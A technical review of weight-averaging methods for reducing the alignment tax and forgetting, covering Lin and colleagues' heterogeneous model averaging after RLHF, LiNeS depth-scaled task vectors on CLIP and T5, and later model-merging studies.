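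The researchers plotted scores on three groups of benchmarks against the reward. As the reward rose from about 5.0 to 6.8, the reading score (F1 on SQuAD and DROP) fell from roughly 17 to 11, and French-to-English translation fell from roughly 30 BLEU to 5. Accuracy on common-sense questions rose and then fell, but stayed between about 53.8% and 54.8%. If differences in reward are log-odds, as in the standard preference model, a gain of 1.8 corresponds to a predicted probability of about 86% that people would prefer the tuned model's answer.

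The reading scores were very low even before RLHF, possibly in part because the answers were long. F1 measures word overlap, so it penalises long answers. If the reference answer is two words long, a correct answer that includes both words scores only 18% at 20 words and 11% at 34. Longer answers could therefore produce a drop as large as the one in the plot without any loss of understanding. The study doesn't test how much each contributed, so averaging may have brought back shorter answers as well as lost ability.

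Rejection sampling caused large losses here even though it trains the model on its own answers, which the comparisons of SFT and RL associated with little forgetting. Training on its own answers is therefore not enough by itself to prevent forgetting. The learning rate may have contributed, since it was ten times DPO's, and DPO kept translation above about 22 BLEU. But PPO used the same low rate as DPO and still lost much of its reading score. DPO also gained less reward, and at equal reward rejection sampling kept more of the old abilities. Lin and colleagues caution that this comparison is unfair to DPO, which does not optimise the reward directly.

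### Averaging against the other remedies

The table lists the main remedies and the range of settings for each. Averaging sets the weights to θ_start + λτ, where λ is the fraction of the task vector τ that the averaged model keeps.

| Remedy | How it limits forgetting | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Uses the model from an earlier round | Rounds 2, 4, 6 and 8 |
| L1 penalty | Charges for the sum of the absolute weight changes | 0.04 to 1 |
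| L2 penalty | Charges for the length of the task vector | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| LoRA | Trains only a low-rank addition | Ranks 16 to 512 |
| Distillation | Charges for differences from the starting model's output probabilities | 0.00001 to 0.1 |
| KL penalty (with PPO) | Charges for divergence from the starting model | 0.05 to 0.2 |
| Replay | Mixes in pre-training text | 0.25 to 4 times the tuning data |
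| Averaging | Blends the weights after training | λ from 0 to 1 |

All the remedies reduced forgetting but also lowered reward. Averaging had a better Pareto front than nearly all the other methods that need no pre-training data. It was also much more effective than the KL penalty. A running average of the weights during training did worse than a single average at the end.

Early stopping is an especially useful comparison because it also keeps the model closer to where it started. If averaging worked only by making the update smaller, one might expect the two methods to perform alike. The difference suggests that a point on the straight line between two models can be better than the points that training passes through.

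The comparison with replay was closer. Averaging did better on translation and common-sense questions, while replay did better on reading, where it had also helped InstructGPT. At the highest setting, replay used 1.6 billion tokens of pre-training text, about 0.13% of the corpus, alongside 400 million tokens of tuning data. The researchers' figure of 0.03% fits a one-to-one ratio of replay to tuning data, but the share is tiny either way.

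Averaging's win on common-sense questions is weak evidence in its favor. In the plots that compare the remedies, all the common-sense scores are within about 1.5 points of each other. A test of 5,000 questions has a standard error of about 0.7 points at this level of accuracy, although testing every model on the same questions reduces the noise in the differences. The translation results are much stronger evidence, because those scores ranged over about 25 BLEU points.

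The experiment may have favoured averaging in two ways. First, to combine rejection sampling with another remedy, Lin and colleagues ran rejection sampling without the remedy and collected the best answers from every round. They then trained the starting checkpoint on these answers with the penalty or other remedy added. The penalised models therefore learned from answers that an already tuned model had written, whereas the averaged model came from ordinary training on fresh answers. Second, adjusting the averaging takes much less computation, because each new value of λ needs only another evaluation, while each new penalty needs another training run. Lin and colleagues therefore tried only a few settings of each rival method to find a good trade-off.

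Averaging takes little effort, which is itself an advantage for developers. LoRA, a rival method, can need a lot of tuning. When the researchers applied it only to the feed-forward parts of the network, they needed a rank of 512 to reach a reasonable reward, but rank 16 was enough when they also applied it to the attention parts.

### How much of the update to keep

Lin and colleagues recommend a ratio of α = 0.2, which they say reduces the alignment tax without hurting alignment. They define the averaged weights as

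(1 − α)θ₀ + αθ

where θ₀ is the model before RLHF and θ the model after it. Read literally, a ratio of 0.2 keeps a fifth of the RLHF update and discards the rest. It would be surprising if that left the reward intact.

Their plots suggest the opposite convention, in which α is the weight of the old model. With rejection sampling, rewards range from about 5.0 to 7.0 along the full curve between the two models, but blends with α between 0.1 and 0.6 cover only the upper half, from 6.0 to 7.0. If α were the weight of the new model, a blend with only 10% of the update would have half the gain in reward. If α is the weight of the old model, α = 0.1 keeps 90% of the update and almost all of the gain, and α = 0.6 keeps 40% of the update and about half of the gain. The DPO curve shows the same pattern. It runs from about 5.0 to 6.5, and blends in this range of α have rewards between 5.6 and 6.4.

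The experiments therefore almost certainly used α for the share of the old model, and the recommended setting keeps about 80% of the update (λ = 0.8). A developer who copied the averaging formula with α = 0.2 would lose most of the alignment tuning. The formulas contain other slips. For instance, the L1 and L2 penalties are added to an expression to be maximised, which would reward the model for moving away from its starting point.

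With this reading, moderate averaging can recover much of the translation score for a small loss of reward. As the share of the update kept in the blend rises from 60% to 90%, the reward rises from about 6.6 to 7.0, while translation falls from nearly 30 BLEU, close to its level before RLHF, to about 10. So 0.8 is not necessarily the best choice for someone who cares about translation.

### The feature-diversity theory

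To explain why averaging works, Lin and colleagues analyse a simple classifier that adds up evidence from n features. Each feature is weak and fails with probability p, pointing to a random class. The classifier makes a mistake when too many features fail at once.

Two models trained for similar tasks may rely on different features. For example, one might recognise a dog by its shape and another by the texture of its fur. The averaged model uses both sets of features, and a larger, more varied set is less likely to be misleading overall. If the tasks have nothing in common, the extra features don't help identify the classes, so averaging brings no gain.

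The researchers measure the benefit as the average gain in accuracy over tasks a and b:

ξ = ½ [ A_a(f_avg) − A_a(f_a) + A_b(f_avg) − A_b(f_b) ]

Here f_a and f_b are the models for the two tasks, f_avg is their average, and A_a and A_b are accuracies on each task. Proposition 5.1 compares the benefit ξ⁽¹⁾ when the two tasks have the same classes with the benefit ξ⁽²⁾ when they have no class in common:

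ξ⁽¹⁾ − ξ⁽²⁾ = F_p( √2 (1 − p) n / √(n + n_o) ) − F_p( (1 − p) √n ) ≥ 0

Here n_o is the number of features that both models use, and F_p is an increasing function that converts strength of evidence into accuracy. In words, averaging helps more when the tasks are similar, and this advantage shrinks to zero as the two models come to rely on the same features. The proof also shows that ξ⁽²⁾ is zero, so the right-hand side is the gain for similar tasks.

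Suppose each model uses 20 features, five of which they share. The averaged model's argument is then (√2 × 20/√25)(1 − p), or about 5.66(1 − p). A single model's is √20(1 − p), or about 4.47(1 − p), so averaging makes the evidence about 26% stronger. With two classes and p = 0.7, each feature is right 65% of the time, and averaging raises accuracy from about 92% to 96%. If the models shared all 20 features, both arguments would be 4.47(1 − p) and averaging would bring no gain.

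The formula seems to overstate the benefit, because it matches averaging the two models' outputs and not their weights. The classifier has two sets of weights, one that selects features and one that assigns them to classes. Lin and colleagues define weight averaging as averaging both. A shared feature then counts double in each set, which gives it four times the influence of an unshared one. Working this through replaces the averaged model's argument with

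√2 (1 − p)(n + n_o) / √(n + 7n_o)

In the example, this is about 4.77(1 − p), which raises accuracy only from 92% to about 93%. If the models share more than half but not all of their features, the argument is slightly lower than a single model's.

This matters because the two models in the experiment probably share most of their features, since one is a tuned version of the other. The theory predicts little gain from averaging such a pair. It also has no trade-off, because averaging leaves both accuracies unchanged when the tasks are unrelated, but a real language model's reward falls as its weights move back towards the starting checkpoint.

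The analysis also leaves out depth. It models a single layer that sorts inputs into classes, while OpenLLaMA-3B generates text one token at a time using 26 layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. The analysis therefore can't show how a change in layer 3 affects layer 20. The theory is most useful for suggesting an idea to test. If alignment and older tasks have more in common in the shallow layers, averaging should help more there than in deep layers.

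### Restoring one part of the network at a time

To test this, Lin and colleagues divided the network into layers 1–8, 9–17 and 18–26. They averaged one part's weights from before and after RLHF and kept the post-RLHF weights in the other two.

The results differed clearly depending on which layers were averaged. Averaging only layers 1–8 improved both the reading score and the reward, a result the researchers call "magical". They found the same pattern in models tuned with DPO and PPO, and later in a 7-billion-parameter model. The surprising gain in reward suggests that some of RLHF's changes to the shallow layers were unhelpful even for the goal it was optimising.

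Feature diversity is one possible explanation. Another is that training adds noise to the shallow layers and averaging removes some of it. The experiment does not distinguish between the two. Averaging the shallow layers of two separate RLHF runs might help tell them apart, since this would reduce noise without bringing back any features from before RLHF.

Lin and colleagues then tried blends in which the ratio varied between parts. Starting from a uniform α of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4, they lowered it by 0.1 in either the deep part alone or the middle and deep parts together. Some of these blends did better on all three groups of benchmarks than blends with a single ratio. If α is the weight of the old model, the successful blends kept more of the update in deeper layers, which agrees with the test of single parts and with the direction of scaling in LiNeS. Read literally, however, the formula makes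 α the weight of the new model. The successful blends would then have kept more of the update in the shallow layers, which contradicts the study's own explanation.

### HMA as an algorithm

HMA chooses the ratios automatically. It splits the layers into K blocks, gives block k its own share λ_k of the update, and looks for the shares with the highest reward at a fixed average:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] over λ₁, …, λ_K, with (λ₁ + … + λ_K)/K = λ

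Here y is an answer from the blended model. With an average of 0.8 and three blocks, for example, the values could be 0.6, 0.85 and 0.95 from shallow to deep. Fixing the average allows a comparison with plain averaging at the same λ.

Optimising the reward directly would need another round of reinforcement learning, so Lin and colleagues use a substitute:

1. Run RLHF as usual and keep the weights from before and after it.
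2. Have the tuned model answer prompts from the RLHF data. Take the 5,000 answers with the highest reward and sample about 2,000 of them.
3. Set starting values for the K shares and build the blended model.
4. Adjust the shares by gradient steps so that the blended model gives these answers as high a probability as possible, keeping the average fixed.
5. Use the blend with the final shares.

Step 4 changes only K numbers and leaves both sets of weights frozen, so it takes far less compute than training. It needs no data from the old tasks, but nothing in it rewards performance on them either. Because the tuned model generated the answers, the optimisation would keep nearly the whole update if the average were not fixed. The fixed average forces it to undo part of the update, and it undoes whichever parts affect the tuned model's answers least.

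Lin and colleagues compared versions with 3, 6 and 9 blocks. With more blocks, the reward was higher at the same average ratio, but the reading score was lower and the overall trade-off was slightly worse. They attribute this to overfitting. With nine blocks, the optimisation has more ways to meet the required average by restoring layers that matter little to the reward, even if restoring them also does little for reading. With three, it has to restore large parts of the network together, which keeps forgetting closer to that of plain averaging. All three versions still did better than a single ratio.

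Using data from an old task to protect it may have only a narrow benefit. The researchers gave labelled reading-comprehension data to AdaMerging, an earlier method that learns an averaging ratio for each layer, and the resulting averaged models did poorly on common-sense questions. A developer who wants to preserve a wide range of abilities cannot easily collect data for all of them, which is the main argument for HMA's indirect approach.

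The formula that Lin and colleagues give for enforcing HMA's constraint makes the ratios add up to α, when they should average α. With three blocks and α = 0.2, the average would be only about 0.07. It is unclear whether the experiments used this formula. If they did, HMA restored much less of the old model than plain averaging did at the same nominal ratio. Comparing the two methods' whole curves would still be fair, because relabeling the points doesn't change the curves.

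On those curves, HMA improved on plain averaging with rejection sampling, DPO and PPO. It did not remove the tax, as the researchers acknowledge.

### Results on larger models

Lin and colleagues also applied HMA to two models with roughly 7 billion parameters. Zephyr-7B-β is a version of Mistral-7B that its developers tuned with DPO, and Zephyr-7B-Gemma is a similar model based on Google's Gemma. The win rate is the share of AlpacaEval 2.0 comparisons in which GPT-4, as judge, preferred the model's answer to a reference answer from GPT-4.

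| Measure | Zephyr-7B-β | Zephyr-7B-β with HMA | Zephyr-7B-Gemma | Zephyr-7B-Gemma with HMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 8.10% | 9.32% | 11.3% | 11.5% |
| Reading (F1) | 37.47 | 38.93 | 41.15 | 42.45 |
| Common sense | 66.34% | 66.55% | 66.3% | 66.4% |
| Translation (BLEU) | 36.55 | 37.23 | 38.09 | 38.71 |

These gains are small. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so the 1.22-point rise in Zephyr-7B-β's win rate corresponds to about ten prompts, and the sampling error at this win rate is about one point. The improvements in common sense are too small to mean much. Reading improved by about 1.5 and 1.3 points, and translation by about 0.7 and 0.6. But all eight scores rose, which is harder to attribute to chance than any single result. The researchers also reused the ratio of 0.2 that they had chosen on OpenLLaMA-3B.

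HMA also recovered only part of what averaging could recover. In the plots for Zephyr-7B-β, blends with more of the old model reach reading scores of about 42, so the rise to 38.93 is roughly a third of the possible gain. The advantage of using less of the old model was that the win rate did not fall.

The table compares HMA only with the unedited models, because the researchers had a limited budget for GPT-4. It is therefore stronger evidence for averaging in general than for separate ratios. The evidence that HMA beats plain averaging on Zephyr-7B-β comes from a smaller automatic judge, PairRM.

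### Later tests of averaging

More recent work suggests that the benefit extends to calibration. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2026), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, interpolated between the weights from before and after alignment. They consistently found blends that were more accurate than both original models and regained much of the calibration lost in alignment. This goes further than Lin and colleagues' results for whole-model averaging, which usually recovered old abilities with some loss of reward. However, the two studies measure different things, so a blend could be more accurate and better calibrated than the aligned model but still give answers that users like less.

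Averaging can also be done during training. *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024) describes an optimiser that combines each gradient with the difference between the SFT model and the pre-trained model, so that each step towards higher reward also moves the model in the direction SFT took it. With Qwen and LLaMA models of 1.8 to 8 billion parameters, this raised the reward and reduced the alignment tax across 14 benchmarks. However, developers can't change the ratio without training again, which is the main convenience of averaging after training.

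*The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge* reports that merging models to fit human preferences can degrade the text they generate, even when overall performance appears to improve. The experiments covered three merging methods and 16 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They included both interpolation and extrapolation, which moves beyond the tuned model (λ above 1). Multiple-choice accuracy would not reveal this damage, so a developer who averages two models should also read samples of the merged model's longer answers.

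## LiNeS: scaling each layer's update by its depth, tested on image models

Lin and colleagues recovered the most lost ability in OpenLLaMA-3B by restoring its shallow layers, and their method HMA then fitted a separate ratio for each group of layers. *LiNeS* (Wang, Favero and colleagues, 2024) introduces Layer-increasing Network Scaling, which avoids this fitting by multiplying each layer's part of the task vector by a factor that increases linearly from the first layer to the last. On eight image-recognition tasks, this restored nearly all the accuracy on other tasks that the models had lost in fine-tuning, and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.2 points.

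LiNeS assumes that shallow layers hold general features, such as edges and textures in a picture, a claim Lin and colleagues also make. It also assumes that fine-tuning's changes to these layers do little for the new task. If both are true, undoing much of the change in the shallow layers should help the old tasks and barely affect the new one. Developers had already applied this idea during training by giving shallow layers a lower learning rate, but LiNeS applies it after fine-tuning.

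### The rule and the algorithm

Wang and colleagues divide a network into L blocks. In a transformer, a block is one layer with its attention and feed-forward parts. LiNeS multiplies the change in block ℓ by

λ(ℓ) = α + β (ℓ − 1)/(L − 1)

The first block gets the factor α and the last gets α + β. With β = 0, every block gets the same factor and the rule is ordinary model averaging. If α is also 1, the rule returns the tuned model unchanged.

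To reduce forgetting in a single model, the researchers set α = γ and β = 1 − γ. The last block then always keeps its whole update, and only γ is left to choose. For a network with 12 blocks and γ = 0.2, block 6 gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 5/11, or about 0.56:

| Block | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the update kept | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

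The average factor is (1 + γ)/2, or 0.6 in this example. LiNeS therefore shrinks the update overall and also changes how it is distributed across layers, so its benefit could come from either change or both.

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute the task vector.
2. Work out which block each weight belongs to, and multiply its change by that block's factor.
3. Multiply the changes to all weights outside the blocks by α.
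4. Add the scaled changes to the starting checkpoint.

Step 3 is questionable for some of the weights outside the blocks. A small factor suits the weights that first turn the input into numbers, because they are the shallowest. But CLIP's image encoder also has a normalisation step and a projection after its last block. With γ = 0.2, these deepest weights keep only a fifth of their update, while the last block keeps all of its update. The experiments do not compare this with giving these weights the full factor.

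Step 2 can also go wrong unnoticed. The published pseudocode identifies blocks by looking for text such as ".layer3." in each weight's name. If a model names its blocks differently, as many do, nothing matches and every weight receives α. The method then becomes plain averaging, which discards 80% of the update when γ is 0.2. Printing the factors before using the edited model would reveal the problem.

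### Forgetting on eight image-recognition tasks

CLIP matches images with text, so it can attempt recognition tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of its ViT-B/32 version, a transformer with 12 blocks, on each of eight tasks. The tasks were recognising car models, textures, traffic signs, handwritten digits, house numbers, indoor and outdoor scenes, and two kinds of aerial or satellite image. They tested each copy on its own task (the target) and on the other seven (the controls). The table shows average accuracy in percent.

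| Model | Target task | Control tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 48.3 | 48.3 |
| Fine-tuned | 90.5 | 38.0 |
| Fine-tuned, then LiNeS | 90.3 | 48.0 |

Fine-tuning lowered scores on the control tasks by 10.3 points, and LiNeS restored 10.0 of them. It also kept 42.0 of the 42.2 points that fine-tuning had gained on the target task.

The researchers also reversed the schedule, keeping the whole update in the first block and scaling down the updates in deeper blocks. Target accuracy dropped sharply, and the control tasks recovered less than with LiNeS. Both schedules use the same factors in opposite order, so the average factor is the same. The difference in results must therefore come from which layers keep their updates, which is good evidence for the premise.

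On a larger set of 20 tasks, models edited with LiNeS kept 99.8% of the tuned models' accuracy on the target task and 97.9% of the starting checkpoint's accuracy on the 19 control tasks. The method also worked on ConvNeXt, an image network that uses convolutions instead of attention, so the effect is not specific to transformers.

Averages over control tasks can hide losses, as Harmon and colleagues showed for language models. Some of the tasks here are closely related, so training on house numbers, for example, may well help with handwritten digits. Such gains could offset losses on other control tasks. On the validation data, the edited models did slightly better on the control tasks than the starting checkpoint, which suggests some backward transfer of this kind.

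The results were weaker for models trained with LoRA:

| Training | Target, before and after LiNeS | Control, before and after LiNeS | Share of the control loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 90.5 → 90.3 | 38.0 → 48.0 | 97% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 84.4 → 84.3 | 44.2 → 46.7 | 61% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 85.8 → 85.5 | 42.8 → 46.7 | 71% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 86.6 → 86.4 | 41.6 → 46.2 | 69% |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 87.5 → 87.2 | 41.6 → 46.3 | 70% |

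LoRA caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning, but LiNeS reversed a smaller part of it. Wang and colleagues describe control performance as restored at every LoRA rank, but the models remain about two points below the starting checkpoint. Full fine-tuning followed by LiNeS did better on both measures than any LoRA model, with or without scaling, so a developer who chose LoRA only to limit forgetting would have done better here with that combination.

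### How γ was chosen, and the missing baseline

Wang and colleagues chose γ separately for each model, by maximising

2 · M_target + M_control

on validation data. M_target is accuracy on the target task divided by that of the tuned model, and M_control is accuracy on the control tasks divided by that of the starting checkpoint. The control tasks used for this choice were the same ones that appear in the results. Overfitting is a minor worry, because there is only one number to fit and the test images were separate. The larger problem is that a developer often does not know which abilities a model will lose, or has no data to test them. A stricter experiment would choose γ with some of the control tasks and report results on the rest.

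The exact choice seems to matter little, however. When the researchers changed the weight on the target task from 2 to 1 or 5, average validation accuracy on the control tasks stayed between 100.8% and 101.9% of the starting level, and target accuracy between 99.8% and 100.2% of the tuned level. Target accuracy also stayed nearly flat over a wide range of γ. A developer with data only from the target task could therefore lower γ until target accuracy begins to fall, though nobody has shown that this would find settings as good as those in the table.

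A more serious gap is that the forgetting experiment doesn't compare LiNeS with ordinary model averaging, which scales every layer's update by the same factor. Averaging also moves a model back towards its starting checkpoint, so it would recover some of the lost accuracy too. With γ = 0.2, the natural comparison is a uniform factor of 0.6, which shrinks the update by the same average amount. The backwards schedule shows that favouring deep layers is better than favouring shallow ones, but it doesn't show how much better LiNeS is than a uniform factor, which could come fairly close.

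The closest evidence comes from a different test, which uses WiSE-FT, a method Wortsman and colleagues introduced in 2022 to make fine-tuned image models more robust. WiSE-FT is the same operation as model averaging. Varying how much of the fine-tuning update is kept, from 0 to 1, traces a curve of accuracy on familiar images against accuracy on unusual ones.

Wang and colleagues applied LiNeS with α = β = 0.5 to 70 CLIP models that differed only in the settings used to fine-tune them on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. With these values, the first block kept half of its update and the last kept all of it. This alone raised average accuracy on ImageNet and on five test sets with unusual images, such as sketches and objects in odd positions. They then blended each edited model with the starting checkpoint, as in WiSE-FT. On average, the resulting Pareto front was better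 than that of WiSE-FT on all five sets, and most of the 70 models improved individually.

The WiSE-FT curve includes every uniform scaling factor, so the advantage of LiNeS must come from its depth schedule rather than from a smaller update overall. All 70 models also used the same setting, which avoids the concern about choosing γ on the control tasks. But these test sets mostly show the same kinds of objects as ImageNet in a different style, so they measure robustness on the target task more than retention of other tasks. The result therefore only indirectly fills the gap in the forgetting experiment.

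### Protecting the shallow layers during training

A developer can also keep the shallow layers close to their old values while training. Wang and colleagues tried four ways of doing this on the same eight tasks:

| Method | Target | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 90.5 | 38.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then LiNeS | 90.3 | 48.0 |
| Learning rate rises linearly with depth, from zero | 90.7 | 46.9 |
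| Learning rate halves with each block towards the input | 89.6 | 46.0 |
| First half of the blocks frozen | 90.4 | 46.8 |
| All blocks frozen except the last | 85.6 | 46.6 |

The linear learning rate came very close to LiNeS, scoring 1.1 points lower on the control tasks and 0.4 higher on the target. Freezing half the blocks did almost as well. LiNeS had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers adjusted γ for each model using the control tasks, whereas each training method is reported with a single fixed design. Tuning the learning-rate schedule might close the gap on the control tasks.

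Which method is more practical depends on whether the model has already been trained. If training has not started, a linear learning rate requires no extra compute, and freezing half the blocks saves some. Once the model is trained, changing the learning rate means repeating the run, while LiNeS needs only arithmetic on the weights and a few evaluations. LiNeS, like plain averaging, is also much easier to adjust. The two approaches could be combined, but the study does not try this.

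Freezing the first six blocks lowered accuracy on the target task by only 0.1 points, which supports the claim that changes to shallow layers are mostly unnecessary. But accuracy on the control tasks was slightly lower when only the last block was trained than when half the blocks were frozen, so changes to deep layers can evidently cause forgetting too. When only one block is trained, it probably has to change more, and all tasks depend on its output.

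In theory, training has one advantage over editing, because deep layers adjust during training to whatever the shallow layers produce. LiNeS changes the shallow layers afterwards, so the deep ones receive inputs they did not learn to handle. In *Rethinking Layer-wise Model Merging through Chain of Merges*, Buzzega, Salami and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of mismatch in models merged from several others, and found that it grew sharply with depth and was worse in a larger model. The mismatch did little harm in Wang and colleagues' experiment, where target accuracy fell by 0.2 points, but that may not hold for much deeper networks.

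### Merging several models into one

Wang and colleagues also used LiNeS to merge models. Suppose a developer has eight copies of CLIP, each tuned to a different task, and wants one model that can do all eight. The simplest approach is Ilharco and colleagues' task arithmetic. It adds up the eight task vectors, multiplies the sum by a single factor λ, chosen using validation data, and adds the result to the starting checkpoint.

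Merging has the same problem as forgetting, because each task vector changes weights that the other tasks rely on. TIES-Merging tries to reduce this conflict by discarding the smallest changes in each task vector, picking one sign for each weight, and averaging only the changes with that sign. If three tasks change a weight by +0.5, +0.3 and −0.2, task arithmetic adds the changes to get 0.6, while TIES drops the negative one and averages the other two to get 0.4. Consensus Merging removes the changes that matter to only one task or to none.

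All three methods then apply a single factor to every layer, and LiNeS replaces this with its rising schedule. To avoid having two numbers to tune, the researchers fix α with a formula:

α = (1/N) · ‖τ_sum‖ / ‖τ_merged‖

N is the number of models, τ_sum is the plain sum of their task vectors, and τ_merged is the vector that the merging method produces. The vertical bars stand for a vector's length. For task arithmetic the two vectors are the same, so α is 1/N, or 0.125 with eight tasks, and the first block receives the average of all the updates. TIES produces a shorter vector, so the second part of the formula raises α to 0.21 to compensate.

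Only β is left to tune, over the same range of values as λ, so LiNeS takes no more computation than the original method. The best β for task arithmetic was 0.3, which gives factors from 0.125 in the first block to 0.425 in the last. For TIES it was 1.4, so the last block received about 1.6 times the merged update. The table shows average accuracy over all the merged tasks, without and with LiNeS. ViT-L/14 is a larger version of CLIP.

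| Method | ViT-B/32, 8 tasks | ViT-B/32, 20 tasks | ViT-L/14, 8 tasks | ViT-L/14, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 69.7 → 74.2 | 60.3 → 63.4 | 84.0 → 86.5 | 74.0 → 77.1 |
| TIES-Merging | 73.6 → 77.2 | 63.1 → 67.2 | 85.6 → 88.0 | 75.6 → 79.6 |
| Consensus Merging | 74.5 → 77.6 | 65.3 → 68.6 | 85.2 → 87.3 | 78.7 → 81.0 |
| Separate tuned models | 90.5 | 90.4 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

LiNeS helped in every case, by two to four and a half points. Unlike the forgetting experiment, this one has a proper baseline, because the researchers also tuned the uniform factor. They tried many combinations of α and β on the eight tasks, and the best always had both above zero. Merged models still perform much worse than separate ones, though. With task arithmetic on eight tasks, LiNeS closed only about a fifth of the gap.

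Wang and colleagues also tried nonlinear schedules, raising (ℓ − 1)/(L − 1) to the power of one half or two. Halfway through the network, the result is 0.71 with the square root and 0.25 with the square, compared with 0.5 on the linear schedule, so the quadratic schedule keeps the middle layers closest to the starting checkpoint.

| Method | Schedule | 8 tasks | 14 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
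| Task arithmetic | Linear | 74.2 | 69.1 | 63.4 |
| | Square root | 73.9 | 67.5 | 62.4 |
| | Quadratic | 73.8 | 69.2 | 64.6 |
| TIES-Merging | Linear | 77.2 | 72.1 | 67.2 |
| | Square root | 76.9 | 70.4 | 65.6 |
| | Quadratic | 76.1 | 71.6 | 67.4 |

The linear schedule was best with eight tasks and the quadratic one with 20, and Consensus Merging showed the same pattern. More tasks mean more conflict, which may favour keeping more of the network near its original state. The differences are small, however, and the researchers kept the linear schedule because it is simpler. They compared schedules only for merging, so a different one might work better against forgetting in a single model.

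The gains were smaller when the merged models had all learned the same task. Averaging the 70 ImageNet models and the starting checkpoint gave 79.99% accuracy, which LiNeS raised to 80.47%. A better method, which adds a model only if it improves the average, gave 81.01% without LiNeS and 81.16% with it. Here the researchers set α to 1, so no layer's update shrank and the deeper layers' updates became larger than averaging alone would make them. This has little to do with protecting general features, and small gains are unsurprising when the models barely conflict.

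### Later tests by other groups

Buzzega and colleagues retested LiNeS on the same eight tasks and obtained nearly the same gain. With ViT-B/32, task arithmetic scored 69.4% and LiNeS scored 73.6%. Several newer merging methods scored about 84% to 86%, so LiNeS alone is no longer competitive for merging image models.

The gain disappeared when they merged LoRA models of rank 16. Task arithmetic scored 51.4% and LiNeS 51.0%, and the larger CLIP model showed a similar small drop. Most methods did poorly in this setting, where the unmodified CLIP scored 48.1%. Buzzega and colleagues suggest that LoRA concentrates the updates for different tasks in the same few directions of the weight space. If so, scaling whole layers would not help, because it cannot separate two updates that overlap within a layer. This result and LiNeS's partial recovery of single LoRA models are reasons for caution about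 using LiNeS on LoRA-tuned models in general.

Adding depth scaling can still improve newer merging methods. In *LARV*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) scaled each layer's update according to the layer's depth, how concentrated the update is in a few directions, and how strongly it interferes with the original weights. They describe this as the first layer-aware scaling of task vectors for merging, although LiNeS came out more than a year earlier. Their most useful test measured how much each factor contributes. With TIES on eight tasks, accuracy was 71.9% with uniform scaling, 75.1% with depth alone and 75.9% with all three factors. For three newer methods, which started at about 83%, depth alone added between 1.5 and 2.4 points. Across the four methods, depth accounted for roughly 80% to 90% of the total gain.

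The LARV results also bear on whether LiNeS works merely by shrinking the update. One version of LARV multiplies the merged update by 0.5 in a third of the layers, by 1 in another third and by 1.5 in the rest. The average factor is 1, the same as with no scaling, so a smaller average factor cannot explain any gain from this version. However, Wang, Deng and colleagues reported only the better of this version and a smoother one for each case, so a reported gain may come from the smoother version.

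With enough data and compute, one can learn the factors instead of fixing their shape in advance. AdaMerging and a similar method, aTLAS, learn factors for each layer and each task. Wang, Favero and colleagues averaged these factors over the eight tasks and found that they also rose with depth and lay close to the LiNeS line. Neither method was built to favor deep layers, so this result independently supports a rising schedule, at least for merging these image models.

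Learning many factors is not always worth the effort. In *AlphaWiSE*, Jain, Hu and colleagues (2026) blended two versions of AudioCLIP, a model that matches sounds, images and text. One version came from ordinary fine-tuning on a series of tasks, and the other from training designed to limit forgetting. The researchers fitted a separate blending ratio for each of 499 groups of weights, using a small store of examples that included 840 from earlier tasks. The fitted blend did better than a single fixed ratio on 25 of 36 measures of retrieval and no better on the other 11.

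## LiNeS on language models: what has been tested and what has not

Wang and colleagues also tried LiNeS on two language models, T5-large and Llama-2 7B. It helped them merge several T5 models into one, and it improved blends of Llama-2 models trained with RLHF. But neither experiment shows whether LiNeS can restore abilities that a language model lost in alignment tuning, because fine-tuning had caused little forgetting in T5, and the Llama-2 experiment measured only the two rewards used in training.

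### T5-large: little forgetting to undo

T5-large has an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the answer. To see which of the two LiNeS suited, the researchers repeated their forgetting experiment with eight question-answering tasks. They took models fine-tuned on one task each, scaled the updates in the decoder, the encoder or both, and tested each scaled model on its target task and the other seven.

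Fine-tuning T5 on one task raised its accuracy on the control tasks, whereas fine-tuning CLIP had lowered accuracy on them by ten points. Before fine-tuning, T5 averaged only 33.1% on the eight tasks, compared with 80.7% for models tuned to each one, so it had little ability to lose. Training on one task probably taught it something useful for the others, such as how to answer in the expected format.

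Scaling the decoder's updates preserved all the accuracy on the target task and slightly improved performance on the control tasks. Performance on those tasks had already improved, so this was a further gain rather than a recovery of lost ability. Scaling the encoder's updates, alone or together with the decoder's, lowered target accuracy and did not improve performance on the control tasks.

The new tasks depended on the updates to T5's encoder, which is hard to reconcile with the reasoning behind LiNeS. The encoder processes the input first, so one might expect its features to be general and its updates to be dispensable. Most current chat models use a single stack to process the prompt and generate the answer, so it is unclear whether they would resemble T5's encoder or its decoder.

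### Merging T5 models

Wang and colleagues went on to merge T5 models, applying LiNeS only to the decoder. The table shows average scores without and with LiNeS.

| Method | 7 language tasks | 8 question-answering tasks | All 11 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.9 | 33.1 | 36.9 |
| Task arithmetic | 71.9 → 76.4 | 63.8 → 67.6 | 63.6 → 66.2 |
| TIES-Merging | 71.6 → 72.0 | 63.0 → 66.0 | 64.0 → 66.4 |
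| Consensus Merging | 73.5 → 75.4 | 68.6 → 69.3 | 67.5 → 67.5 |
| Separate tuned models | 85.9 | 80.7 | 78.7 |

The average gain is about two points, compared with about three for the CLIP models. With task arithmetic on seven tasks, LiNeS closed about a third of the gap to the separate models. With Consensus Merging on 11 tasks, it made no difference. The nine comparisons overlap because the 11-task set combines the other two sets, which share four tasks.

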